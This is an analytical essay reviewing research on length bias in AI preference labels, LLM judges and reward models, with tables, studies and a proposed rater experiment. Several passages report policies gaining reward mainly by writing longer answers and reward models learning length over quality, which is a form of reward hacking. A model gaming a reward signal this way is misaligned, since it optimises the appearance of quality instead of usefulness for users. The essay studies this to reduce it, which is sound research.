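Kabir and colleagues also ran a user study that gave raters better conditions. Twelve programmers, most of them students, compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow, shown in the same format. They could search the web, read documentation and run the code. They averaged about five questions each in 20 minutes, or about four minutes per pair of answers.

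The programmers failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. Seven of the twelve said this was because ChatGPT's explanations were logical and its solutions were comprehensive and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the study found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missed errors.

Still, the programmers preferred the human answer 65% of the time. When they chose ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong in 77% of cases, but choosing its answers at random would have produced a figure of around 63%, because it had answered five of the eight questions wrongly. They rated the human answers higher for conciseness, at 4.16 out of 5 against 3.69, and rated the two sources about equally for comprehensiveness. The survey asked about both qualities before it asked for a preference, which reminded the programmers to consider length as a possible fault,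 whereas a guideline that asks only for the more complete answer doesn't remind raters to do so.

### Defending the choice and living with it

Some projects ask raters to justify their choices, which may give the longer answer another advantage, since most guidelines make an omission a clearer fault than excess. A rater can point to the missing warning about reheating, but has to argue that an accurate bullet point is unnecessary.

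Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, collected experts' written justifications for preferring one answer to another. When asked to compare answers about why people go bald on top of the head but keep hair at the sides, an expert chose the one that gave a hormonal and an environmental cause over one that gave a single theory, and added that both had left out genetics. This judgment is reasonable, and it shows how readily a rater can cite missing content as a reason for a rating.

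Raters can also justify preferring a shorter answer. Xu and colleagues compared their experts' justifications with those of crowdworkers who had rated WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions using web pages. The crowdworkers were far more likely than the experts to cite conciseness as a deciding reason. Xu and colleagues required a justification for every expert judgment, so their data can't show whether having to write one changes which answer a rater prefers.

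Raters also have little to gain from brevity. A contractor who does the job properly reads both answers before choosing, so picking the shorter one saves no time. The user receives only one answer, and someone with a pan of rice to freeze may have to search ten bullets for the two or three that matter. Hosking and colleagues asked their raters to imagine that they had sent the prompt themselves and to score how happy they would be with each response. But a rater who isn't freezing rice can imagine being glad of the extra advice without having to find anything in it. A rater who skims may not even notice how long the answer takes to read. None of these studies measured this difference in effort between raters and users, so its effect on labels remains a plausible guess.

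### When the longer answer deserves to win

Xu and colleagues also provide the best evidence that raters may be right to choose fuller answers. They hired experts in seven fields, including biology, economics and law, to compare pairs of answers to questions from Reddit forums. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and made 260 judgments in all. If length appealed mainly to careless raters, it should have appealed less to these experts than to crowdworkers.

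Completeness was a deciding factor in 12 of the 50 sampled justifications from experts, but in only 6 of the 50 from crowdworkers. Xu and colleagues argue that it takes knowledge to see what an answer has left out, so crowdworkers rely on qualities that are easier to judge. These included specific detail and conciseness, and the crowdworkers sometimes preferred short, direct answers that may have been incomplete.

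Always picking the longer answer matched the experts' choices 68% of the time, and non-experts' choices between 48% and 61% of the time across four sets of comparisons. The two groups judged different questions and different models, so expertise may not explain the whole gap. Experts could also have a length bias. Still, these figures count against the idea that raters choose long answers only because they can't judge the content.

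The type of question matters as well. The experts preferred human answers to those of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in 76% of comparisons on history, which had the most complex questions and the longest human answers, at 356 words on average. People who post on these forums want an explanation, and an answer that covers only one of three causes lets them down. Kabir and colleagues found that 35% of ChatGPT's programming answers weren't comprehensive, even though many of its answers were verbose.

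In another comparison of ChatGPT with Stack Overflow, *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023), developers preferred ChatGPT in 68% of 300 ratings, and in 83% of the ratings for questions about understanding code. They also tended to find its answers more informative and more readable. We can't tell from preference ratings alone whether these developers overlooked errors, as Kabir's participants did, or received better explanations.

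A rater who reads "choose the more complete answer" and picks the longer one will often produce a good label. Raters with this habit are more likely to choose the wrong answer when two sentences are enough to settle the question.

### Separating length from substance

The comparisons by Xu and by Kabir can't show how much length alone contributed, because the answers also differed in content, accuracy and style. To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to change it while keeping the value of the content the same, as Hu and colleagues tried to do for a model judge.

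*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) came close to this with human participants. In the part of the study that varied length, 179 people each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The model's answer to a given question stayed the same, but it came with a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had median lengths of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. With no explanation, participants saw only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence, about nine words in total. The study varied that statement separately, so longer explanations didn't simply come with more confident wording.

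People trusted the same answers more when the explanations were longer, so their added confidence didn't reflect greater accuracy. The data were 25 times as likely if long explanations raised confidence more than short ones as if length made no difference. The evidence that short explanations raised confidence more than no explanation was even stronger. But the extra text didn't help people spot wrong answers. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, participants would have put more confidence in the correct one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% for guessing.

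This is good evidence that people without specialist knowledge take length as a sign of correctness. It is weaker evidence about preference labels, because the participants weren't choosing between answers. The long explanations also contained extra reasoning, which someone trying to learn the subject might have valued.

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) removes that last difficulty. The researchers took ten reviews of scientific papers and made a "uselessly elongated" version of each, with more words but the same content. In a randomised trial, evaluators at an academic conference judged the quality of the reviews. According to Steyvers and colleagues, people found the longer reviews more persuasive and informative. Since the content was the same, this is length bias in the strict sense, and it appeared among people who knew the field. A review of a paper is very different from a chatbot's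 answer about rice, but the same method would work for both.

Length and apparent substance can also affect ratings separately. When Zou and colleagues made the competing answers equally long, GPT-4o's bias towards the more informative one shrank from 59 percentage points to 45 on the same benchmark. Some of the bias therefore came from length, but most of it remained. A developer who corrected only for length would still be rewarding detail that the judge hadn't checked.

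Developers could also get clearer labels by asking raters about omissions and excess separately. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts evaluating AI research reports ticked irrelevant passages as they read and answered a separate question about whether the report covered everything they expected. A contractor using this form could tick the bullet about takeaway rice and still record that the short answer lacked a warning about reheating. Asking about a fault seems to make raters take it more seriously. Hosking and colleagues found that raters' overall scores tracked errors more closely when they had first checked the answers against a list of those errors than when they hadn't seen the list.

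## What happens when the wording changes

Raters tend to choose longer answers even when nobody asks them for detail, so guidelines can't be the only cause of that preference. When researchers gave LLM judges different instructions for the same task, the judges' choices seem to have changed fairly little. But most of these tests measured how well the judges agreed with people or how well the trained models did on benchmarks, not how often the longer answer won under each wording. The results suggest that asking for detail strengthens a preference raters already have, but they don't show by how much.

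### Raters with almost no instructions

Anthropic's 2022 data come close to a baseline without cues to favour detail, because its crowdworkers chose the "more helpful and honest" reply and otherwise used their own judgment. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) plotted those choices against the difference in length between the two replies, and the longer reply tended to win. The longer replies may also have been more useful, so the plot doesn't prove length bias, but it does show that people can favour longer answers when no guideline mentions detail.

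The word "helpful" may have led workers to choose more informative replies, though. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google paper that used the same data, describes the workers' task in one place as choosing the more "helpful and honest" reply and in another as choosing the more "informative and honest" one. If researchers can swap these words without noticing, some crowdworkers probably treated them as equivalent too.

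People who vote on answers for their own reasons get even less guidance. Lambert observed that Arena visitors, for example, keep preferring longer answers. The Google team also tried training on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from Reddit votes. After correcting for length, they found no meaningful improvement over the starting model.

To make this correction, the team fitted a curve that predicts how often evaluators prefer answer A, based on the ratio of A's length to B's. They then took the curve's prediction for two answers of equal length. The team calls the method imperfect because it assumes the curve captures the real relationship. The method can also remove credit that a longer answer earned by including something useful.

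Correcting for length made much less difference with Anthropic's data. Evaluators preferred a policy trained on the crowdworkers' labels to the starting model 64% of the time, or 61% after the correction. Neither the Reddit voters nor Anthropic's workers had a guideline that asked for detail, so something else must explain why length mattered so much more in the Reddit data, perhaps the kind of question or the people voting.

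### GPT-4 and the crowdworkers

LLM judges also have preferences of their own, apart from the guideline they are given. In 2023, Saito and colleagues had the open model Vicuna write 100 answers to each of three writing tasks: a travel blog post about Hawaii, an email to a professor and a blog post comparing smartphones. GPT-4 then judged pairs of answers to the same task, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers recorded a draw unless it picked the same answer both times.

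When one answer was much longer than the other, GPT-4 almost always preferred it. In one verdict it praised both posts about Hawaii, then chose the one that was "more detailed" and offered "a wider range of experiences". The preference rose smoothly with length for the travel post and the email, but was erratic for the smartphone post when the two answers were similar in length. A fixed penalty per extra word would therefore correct too much on some tasks and too little on others.

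Saito and colleagues then compared GPT-4's choices with those of Anthropic's crowdworkers. GPT-4 usually agreed with the workers when they had chosen the longer reply, and agreed much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. The researchers measured verbosity bias as the difference between two rates of disagreement:

P(judge disagrees | people chose the shorter reply) − P(judge disagrees | people chose the longer reply)

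The result was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for the older GPT-3.5, where zero would mean that length made no difference to agreement. GPT-4's disagreement rate was about 33 percentage points higher when people had preferred the shorter reply.

Workers' mistakes could explain part of this gap. If the longer reply is really better in 60% of pairs, and workers pick the better reply 75% of the time, a perfect judge would disagree with 33% of their choices of the shorter reply but only 18% of their choices of the longer one. That difference would give the judge a verbosity bias score of 0.15, even though it has no such bias. These figures are hypothetical, but Anthropic's workers often disagreed with its researchers, so the labels do contain noise.

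Saito and colleagues used the same judge prompt throughout, so their experiment can't show how much its wording contributed to GPT-4's preference for longer answers. The parts of the prompt they print match the MT-Bench prompt, which includes instructions to consider the level of detail and to ignore length. GPT-4 was probably given both instructions, and if so, the instruction to ignore length didn't eliminate the preference.

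Other early tests suggest that the effect depends on the judge and the task. Saito and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zheng and colleagues padded lists by repeating items. The padding fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 more than 90% of the time, but GPT-4 less than 10%. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT-4 preferred shorter summaries of news articles when it judged faithfulness and coverage, though this preference was strong only when it scored one summary at a time. One would expect a coverage criterion to favour length, so a cue in a guideline doesn't always make a judge prefer the longer text.

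### A short prompt and a detailed one

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* includes a more direct test of wording. The Google team had PaLM 2, the company's language model at the time, compare the same pairs of summaries under two versions of the instructions. In the short version, the team asked only which summary was better. The detailed version added OpenAI's definitions of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The team also tried each version with a request to reason about the summaries before choosing.

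The table gives the percentage of pairs in which PaLM 2 agreed with human raters. The team ran similar tests on helpful and harmless replies in conversations.

| Instructions | Summaries | Helpful replies | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Short, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

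Defining what makes a summary good raised agreement by about one percentage point, or half a point when the judge also reasoned first. For the conversations, detailed instructions made almost no difference to agreement or slightly reduced it. PaLM 2 apparently applied fairly settled criteria for a good answer even without definitions.

However, a judge's agreement with people can stay the same while its preference for length changes. Suppose a judge disagrees with people on 24 pairs out of 100. It could have picked the longer summary in all 24 or in none, and its agreement would be 76% either way. The team didn't report how often PaLM 2 chose the longer summary under each version, so the table can't show whether the word "coverage" made it favour longer summaries.

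The team also trained one policy on labels from the short prompt and another on labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning. Human evaluators preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after the length correction, which suggests that its summaries were longer. But when the team compared each policy with the starting model, the correction lowered both win rates by four points (from 63% to 59% for the short prompt, and from 67% to 63% for the detailed one). That suggests the two policies wrote summaries of about the same length. The team doesn't report the lengths, and the request for reasoning could also have affected the labels.

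The main experiment, which compared training on human labels with training on PaLM 2's labels, provides better evidence on length. The human labels came from OpenAI's contractors, whose instructions included a conciseness item that PaLM 2's prompt left out. The starting model's summaries averaged 132 characters, compared with 161 after training on human labels and 164 after training on PaLM 2's labels.

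Summaries grew by 22% with the conciseness item and by 24% without it. If the item had strongly discouraged length, the difference would probably have been larger. But the contractors may have started with a stronger preference for long summaries than PaLM 2 had, and the item may have reduced it. The item also ranked low on the contractors' list.

In another variant, a small version of PaLM 2 scored each summary from 1 to 10 for quality during training, using a prompt without the definitions or any mention of coverage. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 74% of the time, or 65% after the length correction. A policy trained on labels that the small PaLM 2 produced from the detailed prompt won 68% of the time, or 59% after correction. The correction lowered both results by nine points, so asking for quality seems to have encouraged length about as much as asking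 for coverage did. This evidence is indirect, because the two policies also differed in whether training used a separate reward model.

One of the team's examples shows how a judge can pick up a criterion that the definitions don't contain. In some versions of the prompt, the worked example about a lost friendship marks a summary down for coherence partly because it is "long-winded". PaLM 2 then judged two summaries of a post about a long-distance relationship. Its response criticised one as "a bit wordy" and praised the other as "concise", although the first has 27 words and the second has 31.

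Without the worked example, PaLM 2 preferred the same summary but didn't mention length in its reasons. The example probably taught the model to mention wordiness, which it then judged by general impression. One case can't show how common this is, but it is a reason to check a judge's choices against word counts, because a judge can praise brevity and still pick the longer answer.

### Six ways to ask for a score

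In a newer test, *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, score answers from 0 to 9 with each of six prompts. They turned the scores into preference labels and used them to train a smaller model by direct preference optimisation. They kept the judge, the questions and the number of training pairs the same for each prompt.

The simplest prompt contained one answer and an instruction for the judge to rate its overall quality. The other five contained two answers each. Some of these also included a general scoring scale, a request for reasons, or both. The scale reserved the top marks for answers that excel "in all aspects" and gave middling marks to those with "some notable gaps". The scale didn't mention length, and "gaps" is at most a weak cue for completeness.

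The most elaborate prompt replaced the scale with a checklist of four to seven questions. A small language model wrote a new checklist for each user request and was instructed to check whether the answer addressed every part of the request. The judge based its score on how many questions it could answer "yes" and how well the answer met each criterion. One sample checklist, for a bullet-point summary, includes questions about whether the summary covers all the essential aspects and whether the bullets are concise.

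The table shows how well the trained model did on average across five sets of benchmarks.

| What the judge received | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| One answer, no guideline | 43.45 |
| Two answers, no guideline | 41.47 |
| Two answers, request for reasons | 41.75 |
| Two answers, scoring scale | 41.30 |
| Two answers, scoring scale and request for reasons | 41.23 |
| Two answers, checklist and request for reasons | 40.33 |
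| No preference training | 34.03 |

Showing one answer instead of two made more difference than adding a guideline. The scoring scale changed the average by at most about half a point, and the checklist did worst. He and colleagues conclude that simple prompts work better because they don't restrict how the judge assesses quality. They also found that the six prompts produced highly consistent labels. If few labels change, the wording can't have changed the preference for longer answers very much.

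The benchmark scores are weak evidence of answer length. Several of the benchmarks, including MT-Bench, use LLM judges, which may reward longer answers. A prompt that made the trained model wordier could therefore raise its score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

He and colleagues checked for length bias by plotting average answer length at each score from 0 to 9, and found no significant bias. Their figures for individual models fit this finding. One of Google's Gemma models wrote by far the longest answers, at about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and averaged 6.14 points. Llama-3.1-70B wrote answers less than half as long and averaged 7.13, the highest score of the 17 models.

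These averages combine answers to different questions, which can hide a bias towards longer answers. Hard questions tend to get longer answers and may also get lower scores, so a longer answer could usually beat a shorter one to the same question even if long answers as a whole score no better than short ones. The plot also doesn't separate the six prompts. He and colleagues had the answers and scores needed to calculate how often the longer answer won under each prompt, which would have directly measured the effect of wording.

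### Telling a judge to ignore length

A developer who wants to remove length bias might tell the judge to ignore length. Wen and colleagues did this when they used GPT-4o to label Chinese answers for *CHEEMS*. Their data allow a rough comparison with the human annotators, whose instructions included a clause against excess. The table shows the average number of characters in the chosen and rejected answers. The last two rows come from Wen and colleagues' benchmark for testing reward models.

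| Labels | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, training data | 457.92 | 394.18 | +16% |
| Human, training data | 440.18 | 432.84 | +2% |
| Human, benchmark with public prompts | 437.50 | 454.01 | −4% |
| Human, benchmark with real users' prompts | 436.96 | 446.43 | −2% |

Despite the instruction, the answers GPT-4o chose were clearly longer than the ones it rejected. The answers people chose and rejected differed little in length, and the difference went in both directions. This fits what Saito and colleagues found with GPT-4 two years earlier, although the *CHEEMS* annotators had a guideline against excess and Anthropic's crowdworkers didn't.

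The comparison has some weaknesses. GPT-4o labelled many more prompts than the human annotators did, and better answers to those extra prompts may have needed to be longer. Wen and colleagues also didn't run GPT-4o without the instruction. Its preference for length might have been stronger without it, in which case the instruction reduced the preference but didn't remove it.

Wen and colleagues describe the preferences of both GPT-4o and the annotators as not very pronounced. Both slightly preferred the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate, but people tended to choose the shorter one when the difference was very large. A clause in the guidelines against excessive length might explain this reversal, but so might impatience with an answer several times longer than necessary. A single average can hide these opposite preferences.

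GPT-4o's labels still needed correcting after it was told to ignore length, so Wen and colleagues balanced them to make longer and shorter answers win equally often. On real users' prompts, a reward model trained on the original labels agreed with human preferences 74.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for one trained on the balanced labels.

Filtering the labels with human judgments helped much more. Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on the human labels and used it to remove unreliable labels from GPT-4o's set. This raised agreement to 82.1%, and balancing the labels by length as well added only half a point. The filtering may already have removed many of the labels in which GPT-4o favoured length too much, along with errors unrelated to length.

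These tests used models from 2023 to 2025, and newer judges may follow an instruction about length more reliably. A developer can check this by running the judge on the same pairs of answers with and without the instruction.

### Examples can carry instructions too

The experiments so far changed a judge's instructions. For human workers, the closest evidence is about the examples included in instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets that test how well models understand language. Crowdworkers wrote the questions in these datasets after reading instructions that included sample questions.

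On average, 73% of the samples in a set shared that set's most common word pattern, and the same pattern appeared in about 61% of the questions that workers went on to write. In one part of a dataset about time, all three samples contained the phrase "how long", and so did almost 88% of the workers' questions, although workers could have asked about duration in many other ways.

Parmar and colleagues tested whether workers would have written such questions anyway, because the pattern suits the task. For two of the datasets, they compared questions written with and without samples in the instructions. The dominant pattern was much less common without the samples, so the samples had influenced what people wrote.

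More samples didn't necessarily weaken the effect. In several datasets with relatively many samples, the pattern was even more common in the workers' questions than in the samples. The influence also varied within one dataset, where the pattern appeared in 43% of the samples, 74% of the training questions and only 21% of the test questions. Something besides the samples must have differed between the two sets.

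The crowdworkers wrote questions and copied a word pattern, so the finding may not apply directly to length or to raters, who choose between answers. But people who write example answers for AI training do a similar job. If they copy the length of a good example, such as the one about photosynthesis in Mercor's style guide, as readily as the crowdworkers copied "how long", the example could affect their answers more than the guide's advice to balance thoroughness and brevity. Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples, which for a rating guideline would include some pairs where the short answer is rated higher.

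### An experiment on human raters

To measure how much a guideline causes, a researcher could randomly assign raters to different wordings and have them all judge the same pairs of answers. Random assignment matters because projects with different guidelines usually also differ in their raters, questions and models. Four versions would be enough to separate the effect of a cue from that of a conciseness clause:

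| | No conciseness clause | Conciseness clause |
|---|---|---|
| **No cue** | "Choose the better answer." | "Choose the better answer. Penalise needless length." |
| **Cue** | "Choose the better answer. Good answers are detailed and complete." | "Choose the better answer. Good answers are detailed and complete. Penalise needless length." |

The main result would be how often the longer answer wins under each version. If it won 60% of the time with the plain instruction and 68% with the cue, the cue would have raised its win rate by eight percentage points. The 60% would reflect the raters' own tastes and any real advantage of the longer answers. The version with both additions would show whether a conciseness clause cancels the cue or whether raters mostly ignore the clause.

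The pairs should include three kinds of extra length. In some, the longer answer should repeat the shorter one in more words, so that any preference for it is length bias. In others, it should add a fact the user clearly needs, to check whether the clause makes raters mark down useful content. In the rest, as in the two answers about freezing rice, it should add correct advice that many users don't need. Cues probably influence raters most in this third group, because raters have to decide how much is enough.

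Such an experiment needn't be expensive. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% takes about 1,470 independent judgments per version, at the usual 5% significance level and with the usual 80% chance of finding a real effect. Four versions would need about 5,900 judgments, which would cost less than £1,800 at the £0.30 that Hosking and colleagues paid for rating a pair of answers. Judgments by the same rater tend to be similar, which might double the number required. Even then, the experiment would cost a small fraction of the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a modest data contract.

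A difference of five percentage points would be worth detecting because training can amplify it. With the penalty weight used earlier for the rice answers, a rise from 60% to 65% would multiply the odds of a long answer at the theoretical optimum by about 200. Researchers would also have to train a model on the labels from each version and measure the length of its answers to find the effect in practice.

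The same design could test whether giving verbosity its own scale reduces length bias. Nvidia's annotators score verbosity separately from helpfulness, so a researcher can check whether the two scores rise together. But a weak relation wouldn't prove that the separate scale had made a difference, since all the annotators used it and might have behaved the same way without it. To test this, half of the raters in each group could score verbosity before choosing an answer, while the other half only choose. If the scale works, the first half should pick the padded answers less often.

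LLM judges are easier to test than human raters, because the same judge can rate every pair under every version of the guidelines without remembering the others. Human raters need a longer study as well as a quick one, because contractors work on a project for weeks while their managers correct them. A one-day experiment would measure how people respond to a sentence they have just read. The effect could be stronger than on someone who skimmed the guideline a month ago, or weaker than on someone whose manager keeps enforcing it.

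## How longer answers win in labels and reward models

Longer answers beat shorter ones in most of the preference datasets measured, though often by a small margin. Training can enlarge that margin, first when the reward model relies on length more than the labels justify, because length is easier to learn than quality, and again when the policy moves towards whatever scores highest. Some reward models from 2023 learned little besides length. Developers have since tried to correct this, and several newer reward models penalise long answers, at least on maths questions. Some of the largest margins occur in datasets whose labels didn't come from raters following a guideline, so guideline wording can't be the only cause.

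### How a small margin grows

Suppose, as in the earlier rice example, that raters pick the longer of two answers 60% of the time, but that both answers are equally useful. The reward gap is again ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, and its effect on the policy depends on the penalty weight λ, which many papers call β. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives the policy that best satisfies the training objective:

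trained policy(y | x) ∝ starting model(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / λ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer, the trained policy's odds of writing the longer one are exp(0.405/λ) to 1. This is the raters' odds, 1.5 to 1, raised to the power 1/λ.

| λ | Odds of the longer answer | Share of longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
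| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

At λ = 1 the policy reproduces the raters' split, and smaller values exaggerate it.

The calculation assumes that the answers differ only in length, that the reward model has learned the raters' win rate exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. The result also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore produce different policies.

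A real policy can also write answers of more than two lengths. If a medium answer beats a short one 60% of the time, and a long answer beats the medium one 60% of the time, the two reward gaps add up to 0.81. The formula then predicts that the long answer beats the short one 69% of the time, even if no rater compared them. At λ = 0.1, the policy's odds of writing the long answer instead of the short one would be about 3,300 to 1. Raters might have found the long answer excessive beside the short one, but the reward model would have no label from that comparison.

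### Three datasets from 2023

Singhal and colleagues trained models on three datasets to find out how much of the apparent benefit of RLHF came from longer answers. In WebGPT, people compared about 19,600 pairs of answers to general questions. Stack takes its labels from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the researchers used 100,000 of its pairs. In RLCD's 40,000 pairs, a language model wrote both replies, and the labels came from the model's instructions instead of from raters. The model wrote the reply labelled as worse under instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

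For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and then a policy, both built on Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta. The table gives average lengths in tokens.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer answer wins | Length before training | Length after training | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | Upvotes | 59.6% | 203 | 257 | 53% |
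| RLCD | Instructions to a model | 63.1% | 59 | 94 | 27% |

The last column comes from sorting answers into groups 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, rewards barely rose among answers of similar length, so nearly all the improvement came from writing longer answers. That result depends on few answers, because the trained model's answers were so much longer that their lengths hardly overlapped with the starting model's. With a stronger penalty, which kept answers shorter, still only 15% of the improvement was not due to length.

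WebGPT had the smallest margin in its labels and the largest growth in length, so the margin alone doesn't predict what training will do. The reward models are a better clue. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.67 for RLCD and 0.55 for Stack, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The WebGPT reward model agreed with raters on 61.5% of pairs, only about six percentage points more than a rule of always choosing the longer answer. Stack's reward model beat that rule by about ten points. Stack answers also had less room to grow, because they were already close to the experiment's maximum length.

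### Rewarding nothing but length

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The target for WebGPT was 156 tokens. An answer of exactly that length got a reward of 1, and an answer half as long or one and a half times as long got 0.5.

A panel of 12 simulated judges based on OpenAI models compared the resulting answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts per dataset. The table shows how often each policy won, with its average answer length in brackets.

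| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Trained to reach the target length | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Trained to reach the target length, with λ = 0 | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| No training, longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length formula did about as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of preference labels. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been because the judges favoured long answers. But that doesn't fully explain the results for WebGPT and RLCD, where the longest of eight answers from the model without length training was longer than the length-trained policy's answer but won less often.

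Training for length had therefore changed more about the answers than their length. The researchers suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model caused this. The starting model is unlikely to fill space by repeating a sentence, so the penalty discourages repetition more than added description. When they removed the penalty, by setting λ to 0, the RLCD answers grew to 163 tokens and lost nearly all their advantage.

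A policy rewarded only for length can therefore write things people want. In the rice example, the extra text might include the warning to reheat rice only once, but it might equally be the bullet about takeaways. The formula gives both the same credit, and so does a reward model that has learned to reward only length.

### Why the reward models relied on length

Longer answers won 55.7% of the labelled pairs, which seems too small a margin to explain why length correlated so strongly with reward. To find the cause, Singhal and colleagues tracked each pair over repeated rounds of training, recording how much higher the reward model scored the chosen answer than the rejected one.

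Most of these differences in score stayed close to zero, so the model never learned what separated the two answers in those pairs. When it scored one answer much higher than the other, that answer was usually the longer one, whether or not raters had chosen it. The model seems to have learned "longer is better" from a fairly small set of easy examples and applied it to the rest.

This is a second way for a small margin to grow, before the policy is trained. Length is visible in every answer, whereas the reasons for a rater's choice may be subtle, inconsistent or too hard for a small model to detect. A cue in a guideline would probably do most damage when raters disagree about everything else, because a slight but consistent preference for fuller answers may then be the clearest pattern in the data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so labels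 this noisy do occur. None of the three datasets tests the idea directly, because their researchers didn't vary the instructions to raters.

### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues tried seven remedies, four during policy training and three in the labels or the reward model. For each remedy, the table shows the average answer length in tokens and, in brackets, how often the simulated judges preferred its answers to those from standard training.

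| Remedy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, for comparison | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Standard training, for comparison | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Raise λ from 0.04 to 0.12 | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Rescale the rewards | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Subtract reward for length | Failed | Failed | 72 (44%) |
| Leave long answers out of training | 127 (48%) | Failed | Failed |
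| Balance the labels by length | No result | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
| Add pairs with an answer to another prompt | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |
| Train the reward model only on low-confidence pairs | 141 (44%) | 244 (44%) | 97 (50%) |

Penalising or excluding long answers made training fail in four of six attempts, meaning that the reward didn't rise. This is further evidence that the policies had few other ways to score better.

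The formula for the optimal policy predicts that a larger λ will weaken the effect of any reward gap, and raising λ in training is a rough test of this. Doing so cut the growth in answer length from 130 tokens to 20 on WebGPT, but on RLCD it produced slightly longer answers than standard training. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how much longer answers will become in a particular training run.

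Balancing the labels had the most varied results. The researchers removed pairs until longer answers won half the time, whatever the difference in length. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and still beat the standard policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing seems to help only when a reward model can learn something other than length from the labels.

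Adding pairs in which one answer was written for another prompt worked better for the reward models. These pairs train the model to prefer an on-topic answer to an off-topic one, whatever their lengths. The correlation with length fell on all three datasets, to 0.35 on WebGPT, without loss of accuracy. The policies still wrote longer answers than the starting model. The simulated judges may have some length bias, in which case the table makes remedies that shorten answers look worse than they are.

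### Fourteen datasets, ten reward models

Hu and colleagues found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 popular preference datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. They attribute this to human labellers' preference for detail.

The datasets only partly support that explanation. One takes its preferences from Reddit votes, and another takes its labels from a reward model. The included version of Anthropic's dataset replaces the preferred replies with ones by GPT-4, so any length gap there partly reflects how GPT-4 writes. Some of the datasets also overlap, since two are versions of UltraFeedback and others combine existing datasets. The 14 datasets therefore provide far fewer than 14 independent measurements of raters' taste.

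The same team had ten common reward models score the concise, ordinary and detailed answers from its tests of GPT-4 as a judge. All ten gave the concise answers the lowest average score and the detailed answers the highest. In nine of the ten, brevity lowered the average score more than extra detail raised it, compared with the ordinary answers.

Hu and colleagues treat this ranking as a sign of length bias, but the reward models may just have learned what people like. The study's 25 human evaluators, all professionals or researchers in the tech industry, ranked the answers the same way. They preferred the concise answer to the ordinary one 11% of the time, and the detailed answer to the ordinary one 62% of the time.

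LLM judges' preference for length also has a limit. When GPT-4 compared its own answers of different lengths with its ordinary ones, which averaged 364 words, the win rate rose with length up to a point:

| Average length in words | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 146 | 21% |
| 355 | 47% |
| 541 | 63% |
| 708 | 71% |
| 913 | 67% |

A reward model trained on such verdicts would have good reason to favour long answers, though not endlessly long ones.

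Direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, also lengthened answers. It made those from Tülu 2, a family of open models, 39% to 45% longer and raised their win rate against GPT-4. When Hu and colleagues compared the answers with GPT-4 answers of similar length, the gain shrank by between a sixth and a third, depending on model size. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on length, unlike the gain in reward on WebGPT.

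### A gap of 16 characters

The preference for length can also be very small. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, analysed Anthropic's public dataset of about 169,000 labelled pairs. The chosen texts averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of roughly three words.

The printed sample rows include the whole conversation, which is identical in both texts apart from the last reply. If the length counts also include the whole conversation, they understate the percentage difference between the replies. For example, if three-quarters of the text were shared, the chosen replies would be about 7% longer rather than 2%.

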